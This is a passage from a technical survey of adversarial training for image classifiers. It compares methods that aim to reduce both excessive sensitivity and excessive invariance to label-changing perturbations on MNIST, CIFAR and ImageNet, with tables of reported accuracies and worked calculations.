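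Class scores can also change a lot without changing the prediction. Suppose a network gives a cat picture scores of 6 for "cat" and 1 for "dog", and gives the same picture redrawn as a dog scores of 3.5 and 3. The scores differ greatly between the two pictures, but the network predicts "cat" for both. Tramèr and colleagues make the general point that robustness at a large radius forces the final decision to be too invariant but implies nothing about the earlier layers.

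For photographs, the evidence suggests that existing robust networks are still too sensitive. Gaziv and colleagues compared people with a second network that had the same architecture and robustness training as the guide but a different random start. Along the directions the guide had found, people typically needed changes about twice as large before their answers shifted as often as the network's did. This does not rule out other directions in which people change their answers first, because the method only searches for changes that affect a network.

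Finding those directions would require something like the MNIST experiment, in which researchers would make label-changing photographs without using the networks under test, confirm the new labels with people, and compare matched networks with and without robustness training. The deceptive images from Bartoldson and colleagues would be a biased test of their own network, because they include only cases where its label matched people's. The images could be used to test other networks, although similarly trained networks might share some of the bias. Tramèr and colleagues suggest producing candidates automatically with a network that is robust only to very small changes, because its gradients can already turn one CIFAR-10 class into another. On MNIST, even models trained at small radii missed more label changes than an undefended model did, so a test on photographs would be informative at both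 standard and larger radii.

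## Training experiments that try to reduce both errors

Ordinary adversarial training rewards a network for keeping its prediction throughout the ball, even where people see a new class. Researchers have tried adding variety to the training images, correcting the labels of altered images, and shrinking the ball around images that are close to another class. Only two of these experiments, both on MNIST, measured invariance errors as well as sensitivity errors. The rest measured accuracy on unaltered images and robust accuracy, which counts only sensitivity errors.

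### Rotating and shifting the training digits

In the constructed task with an overly robust feature, x₁ determines the true label, while x₂ only happens to predict it in the dataset. Tramèr and colleagues point out a possible remedy for someone who knows that x₂ is irrelevant, which is to give it a random value in every training input. A classifier that relies on x₂ is then right only half the time, even without an attack.

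This exposes the problem with a large radius but doesn't make that radius safe. At a radius of 0.6, an attacker can push x₁ past zero from either side. If all the other features are random, every classifier has a robust error of at least 50%, compared with 4.5% for the classifier that used x₂ in the original task.

For MNIST, Tramèr and colleagues used rotations and shifts that don't change a digit's label. During training, the attacker tried ten random combinations of rotation and shift on each digit, ran 40 steps of PGD on each result, and kept the most damaging image. The L-infinity radius ranged from 0 to 0.4. At radii of 0.25 and above, training worked only if they started at 0.2 and raised the radius by 0.05 every five passes through the data. In testing, the attacker tried every allowed rotation and shift, with 100 steps of PGD for each.

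They measured both errors. Robust accuracy against this combined attack fell as the radius grew, as they had expected. The attack resembles their own method for making label-changing digits, so a network that resisted it at a large radius would have to mislabel some of those digits. On the label-changing digits at radius 0.4, networks trained with rotations and shifts agreed with people more often than networks trained without them. At large radii, though, the networks trained with rotations and shifts still agreed with people less often than an undefended network did.

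Some of the improvement may come from weaker robustness. A network trained to handle rotations and shifts may be less robust to plain L-infinity changes, in which case its prediction would change more often on any altered digit. Comparing networks with equal L-infinity robustness, instead of equal training radii, would test this explanation.

Training on rotated and shifted images also doesn't stop a classifier from relying on some overly robust features. One example, from Tramèr and colleagues, is the number of pixels brighter than 1/2, which hardly changes when a digit is moved or turned. The training images would have to vary in stroke thickness to make that count unreliable.

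### Training on altered digits with human labels

A more direct approach is to train the network on altered digits with the labels that people give them. Rauter and colleagues did this with their 500 human-labelled digits, some of which probably still showed the original class.

In the sequential experiments, the researchers took the ordinary and adversarially trained networks described earlier and trained each one further on the 500 digits alone, using either the human labels or the algorithm's labels. In the simultaneous experiment, they started from the ordinary network, and each training step used 1,000 fresh PGD images with their original labels and the 500 digits with human labels.

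The table gives accuracy on unaltered digits, robust accuracy on 100 digits attacked with PGD at 0.3, and agreement with people on the 100 hand-made digits.

| Training | Unaltered digits | Robust accuracy | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| Adversarial | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| Ordinary, then 500 digits with algorithm's labels | 7.9% | 7.8% | 25.9% |
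| Adversarial, then 500 digits with algorithm's labels | 92.0% | 17.4% | 28.0% |
| Ordinary, then 500 digits with human labels | 95.0% | 0.0% | 77.9% |
| Adversarial, then 500 digits with human labels | 99.0% | 52.1% | 67.0% |
| Simultaneous, human labels | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

Training with the algorithm's labels reduced the ordinary network's accuracy on unaltered digits to 7.9%, which is worse than guessing. This is easier to explain if the algorithm's label was the target digit, because many of the images would then have looked like one digit but been labeled as another.

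With human labels, sequential training raised the adversarially trained network's agreement with people by 9 points but lowered its robust accuracy by 37. After the PGD images were removed, training no longer rewarded the network for resisting them. Simultaneous training raised agreement by 13 points and lowered robust accuracy by only 10 compared with adversarial training alone.

No trained network beat the 80.0% agreement of the ordinary one. Even the ordinary network did slightly worse after training on the 500 digits with human labels. There may have been too few examples, or they may have differed too much from the test digits, which a person made with a pixel editor. By the same estimate as before, the simultaneous network must have given the new label to at least 28 of the roughly 57 test digits that had changed class.

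Each test used 100 images, so the 13-point gain and the ten-point loss are both only about two standard errors, and the true size of the tradeoff is uncertain. Results also fluctuated during simultaneous training. After 923 steps, the network had 87% robust accuracy and 76% agreement, both higher than at the end of training. Rauter and colleagues offer this as an example of what stopping early could achieve. Picking the best step from a fluctuating test curve tends to overstate performance, so the result needs to be confirmed on new images.

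### When simultaneous training is the best choice

Rauter and colleagues combine the two scores according to how often a network would face each kind of attack. They call the mix ψ. Their printed formula has the same count above and below the line, which would make ψ always equal to 1. Their text is clear, however: ψ is 0 if all attacks are ordinary perturbations such as PGD, and 1 if all are label-changing digits. So ψ is the share of attacks that try to cause invariance errors, and the combined score is

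ψ × (agreement with people) + (1 − ψ) × (robust accuracy).

The scores in the table give, in percent:

- ordinary training: 80ψ
- adversarial training: 88.9 − 31ψ
- simultaneous training: 79 − 8ψ

Simultaneous training overtakes adversarial training when 79 − 8ψ = 88.9 − 31ψ, which gives ψ = 9.9/23 ≈ 0.430. Ordinary training overtakes simultaneous training when 80ψ = 79 − 8ψ, which gives ψ = 79/88 ≈ 0.898. The simultaneous network is therefore best when between 43% and 90% of attacks are label-changing digits, and the sequential networks are never the best. The simultaneous network's lead is largest at about 80%, where it scores 72.6% and the ordinary and adversarial networks both score 64.1%.

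A fixed mix is a questionable model of an attacker, who could use whichever attack works better. Against such an attacker, each network's score is the lower of its two results, which is 0% for ordinary training, 57.9% for adversarial training and 71.0% for simultaneous training. I find this comparison the stronger argument for the simultaneous network, although it still fails on about three in ten of the hand-made digits.

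### Softer targets for attacked photographs

People can label 500 digits, but not the millions of altered images that adversarial training on photographs produces. In *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, Addepalli, Jain and colleagues tried to train networks without human labels for the altered images. They used CIFAR-10 and an L-infinity radius of 16/255, twice the usual one. At that radius, some attacked images still show the original class and others do not.

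Ordinary adversarial training gives conflicting targets at this radius. In one example, an attacked image of a frog looks partly like a deer but keeps the training label "frog". With standard PGD training, raising the radius from 8/255 to 16/255 reduced accuracy on unaltered images from 81.12% to 64.93%. Two stronger methods lost less accuracy on unaltered images, but training at the larger radius reduced their robust accuracy even at that radius. For TRADES, one of the two, robust accuracy at 16/255 fell from 19.27% to 10.10%.

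Their own method, Oracle-Aligned Adversarial Training, works as follows:

1. The radius starts at 4/255, stays there for the first quarter of training, and then grows steadily to 16/255.
2. Up to 12/255, training is conventional. The network learns the labels of the unaltered images and learns to give each attacked image the same prediction as its original.
3. Beyond 12/255, training alternates between two kinds of attacked image.
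4. In one kind of step, the attack may change what the image shows. It first makes a large change δ_far, which may exceed 16/255, and then cuts this back to the current radius. The target for the smaller change is a blend of two predictions, α f(x) + (1 − α) f(x + δ_far), where f(x) is the list of probabilities that the network gives to the classes.
5. In the other kind of step, the attack has to fool the network while keeping the image similar to the original. The target is the prediction for the unaltered image.

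To measure similarity in step 5, they used LPIPS, which compares the features that two images produce inside a network. LPIPS distances from a standard network did not separate attacks that change the visible class from attacks that don't. Distances from an averaged copy of the robust network they were training separated them better. But they ran this check without human labels, counting attacks on a robust network as class-changing and attacks on an undefended network as class-preserving.

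For CIFAR-10, α fell from 1 to 0.8 during the last part of training. Suppose the network gives the original frog 90% for "frog" and 5% for "deer", and gives the strongly altered image 30% and 60%. With α = 0.8, the target is 78% "frog" and 16% "deer". Even if the network gave the strongly altered image 100% for "deer", "deer" would lead in the target only if "frog" had led by less than 25 points on the original. The method therefore lowers the network's confidence in the old label but rarely trains it to predict the new one.

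The table compares versions of the method on the ResNet-18 network. Accuracy under attack is scored against the original labels. The Square attack does not use the network's gradients, and Addepalli and colleagues believe its images preserve the class people see. AWP is the strongest earlier method in their comparison.

| Training | Unaltered images | Gradient attack, 8/255 | Gradient attack, 16/255 | Square attack, 16/255 |
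|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWP at 8/255 | 80.47% | 50.06% | 19.66% | 28.51% |
| Fixed 16/255, without steps 4 and 5 | 71.64% | 47.59% | 25.91% | 31.75% |
| Growing radius, without steps 4 and 5 | 77.16% | 50.49% | 24.93% | 32.01% |
| Full method | 80.24% | 51.40% | 22.73% | 31.16% |

The full method matches AWP on unaltered images and is more robust at both radii. Letting the radius grow accounts for most of the recovered accuracy, adding 5.5 points. The steps meant to align the network with people add another 3.1 points, but they lower robust accuracy against the gradient attack at 16/255 by about two points. This drop may occur because the network responds correctly to images that have changed class, or because it is less robust. Scores based on the original labels don't separate these explanations.

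Addepalli and colleagues offer indirect evidence for the better explanation. They observed that high-contrast photographs keep their class under larger changes than low-contrast ones. Their method's advantage over AWP was larger on high-contrast photographs, where robustness is more clearly desirable. This is a sensible check, but it again measures sensitivity errors and does not test whether the network changes its label when people do.

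The main weakness is that the network's own prediction stands in for the human label. If an attack changes an image of a frog so that people see a deer, but the network still predicts "frog", both parts of the blended target are "frog" and training reinforces the mistake. The substitute works only when the network responds to the change, so it fails on the images that cause invariance errors.

### Masking changes pixel by pixel

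Huang, Menkovski and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrated Adversarial Training*, treat the problem as mislabelled training data. They split the adversarial training loss into a part from attacked images whose true label is unchanged and a part from those whose true label has changed. The second part has the same effect as mislabelled examples, so they try to remove it.

One method first runs an ordinary attack to get a change δ. A second network then produces a mask M with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, and the classifier trains on x + M ⊙ δ, in which each pixel's change is multiplied by its mask value. The second network learns to keep the attack effective while keeping the classifier's loss on the original label low, so the classifier takes the place of a human labeller. On MNIST, the masks mostly protected the digit's strokes and let the attack alter the background.

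Huang and colleagues measured accuracy and sensitivity errors. Their best MNIST network, trained with perturbations of up to 0.4, had 99.1% accuracy on unaltered digits and 96.2% robust accuracy against perturbations of up to 0.3. Ordinary adversarial training with perturbations of up to 0.3 gave 99.2% and 92.3%, respectively.

This improvement probably made invariance errors more common. A person editing digits by hand changed the label of 26% of them within a norm bound of 0.3, so a network with robust accuracy above about 74% must make some invariance errors. If the measured robust accuracies are close to the true ones, the minimum rate of these errors rises from about 18% with ordinary adversarial training to 22% with the new method. The 26% comes from only 50 digits, but a different figure would give the same four-point increase as long as both networks' robust accuracies were still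 above the corresponding limit.

Huang and colleagues also define a better target, the calibrated robust error, which is another name for the exact-in-the-ball risk in the formal argument. They prove that it is never smaller than the usual robust error, but the proof assumes that the classifier disagrees with the oracle somewhere in each ball where the class changes. This excludes the classifier we would most like to have, one that matches people throughout such a ball. That classifier would have no calibrated error there but would still count as an error under the usual definition.

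### Choosing a radius for each image

Another option is to keep the original labels and choose a radius for each image so that its ball doesn't reach another class. In the theory of variable radii, each radius depends on the distance to data with a different label. Practical methods have instead set each radius using the network being trained.

*Instance adaptive adversarial training*, by Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman, gives each training image its own attack radius. On CIFAR-10, the method starts with about ten passes at one fixed radius, because an untrained network makes random predictions that would shrink every radius. It then tests each image with PGD at a radius slightly larger than the image's current one. If the network keeps the right label, the radius grows. If the network fails there but succeeds at the current radius, the radius stays the same, and if it fails at both, the radius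 shrinks. The method smooths these updates and then trains on a version of the image attacked within the new radius. If the network gets the unaltered image wrong, it trains on that image without an attack.

The table shows accuracy with one fixed radius and with adaptive radii. The CIFAR attacks used a radius of 8/255. The ImageNet attacks used a radius of 16/255 and targeted a randomly chosen class.

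| Dataset and network | Unaltered images, fixed → adaptive | Robust accuracy, fixed → adaptive |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 83.20% → 87.26% | 42.36% → 41.16% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 86.85% → 91.34% | 44.84% → 46.54% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 55.11% → 63.90% | 19.91% → 17.11% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 50.99% → 62.71% | 35.82% → 22.72% |

Accuracy on unaltered images rose by 4 to 12 points. Robustness fell slightly on the CIFAR datasets and by 13 points on ImageNet at a radius of 16/255. At the more usual ImageNet radius of 4/255, the adaptive network was more robust (61.52% against 50.89%).

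It is less clear whether the radii follow human labels. Balaji and colleagues looked at samples themselves and found that images with small radii were often ambiguous and turned into a visibly different class at 16/255, while images with large radii kept their class. This is encouraging, but they did not ask independent labellers, and there is reason for doubt because the update rule depends on the network's predictions. Suppose an attack changes a photograph of a bird by 6/255 and people now see a deer. If the network also predicts "deer", the radius shrinks, as it should. If the network still predicts "bird", the attack has failed, so the radius grows beyond 6/255 and training strengthens the invariance error. The radius can also be too small, for example if a meaningless change of 3/255 makes the network predict "frog".

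Certified training has the same difficulty. In *Adaptive Certified Training*, Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard (2023) use interval bounds to find the largest radius at which they can prove that the network keeps the right label. They calculate a margin that is negative wherever the proof succeeds and rises as the ball grows, then search for the radius at which it reaches zero. Training lowers the margin at that radius, which increases the provable radius. Two search steps are usually accurate enough, but each training step takes about 3.3 times as long as with a fixed radius.

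The experiments measured accuracy on unaltered images and the average certified radius, which is given here as a share of the largest radius allowed. The "tuned" methods also give some weight to the ordinary loss on unaltered images.

| Dataset and largest radius | Method | Accuracy | Average certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.4 | Fixed radius | 97.61% | 94.69% |
| MNIST, 0.4 | Adaptive radius | 98.42% | 95.01% |
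| CIFAR-10, 8.8/255 | Fixed radius | 48.94% | 41.23% |
| CIFAR-10, 8.8/255 | Fixed radius, tuned | 62.84% | 40.70% |
| CIFAR-10, 8.8/255 | Adaptive radius, tuned | 64.63% | 41.20% |

On CIFAR-10, adding the ordinary loss to the fixed-radius method produces most of the improvement in accuracy. The adaptive radius has a clearer advantage among more accurate networks. At 75% accuracy, it raises the average certified radius from 9% to 18% of the limit.

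Training enlarges each ball as far as the proof allows, up to a maximum radius, so only that maximum could keep the balls from reaching another class. Nurlanov and colleagues call it a "perceptual" limit, but on MNIST they set it at 0.4, where a person with a pixel editor changed the label of 88% of digits. Their average certified radius on MNIST is 0.95 × 0.4 = 0.38. If no radius exceeded its digit's class-change distance, the average could be at most 0.26 × 0.3 + 0.74 × 0.4 ≈ 0.374, because a person could change 26% of digits at 0.3. The certified radii therefore appear too large for some digits, although the difference is small enough for sampling error in the 26% to explain it. Either way, the radii don't show the large reductions we would expect if the method had detected which digits are easy to redraw.

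### Work from 2025 and 2026

*SORA* (2026), a paper on faster adversarial training, still uses a fixed radius of 8/255 on several datasets to match previous work. It relies on the assumption that imperceptibly small changes do not normally alter the class. This assumption is reasonable for most photographs, but the human study of CIFAR-10 found some label-changing images at this radius.

Wang and Liu (2025), in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, address invariance more directly. They compared a network's class scores before and after an attack on CIFAR-10. In an ordinary network, the scores changed more on images where random noise caused a mistake than on other images. But in an adversarially trained network under a PGD attack, the scores changed less on the images that fooled the network. Wang and Liu conclude that the network had already learned to ignore changes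 to these images too well, and that the remaining problem was a badly placed class boundary.

They therefore add a loss that makes the network's response grow in proportion to the change. If x′ is the attacked image and h(x) is the network's internal response or its class scores, the aim is

‖h(x + t(x′ − x)) − h(x)‖ = t ‖h(x′) − h(x)‖ for every t between 0 and 1.

Wang and Liu's loss trains a network to change its response in proportion to the change in the image. Halfway to the attacked image, the response should have changed by half as much as at the attacked image itself. They report better accuracy and robustness than earlier methods on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a smaller version of ImageNet, but neither measure counts invariance errors. The new loss could stop a network from treating every change as noise, but the attacked image keeps its original label in training. If the attack makes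 a frog look like a deer, the network's scores may move steadily towards "deer", but it must still predict "frog".
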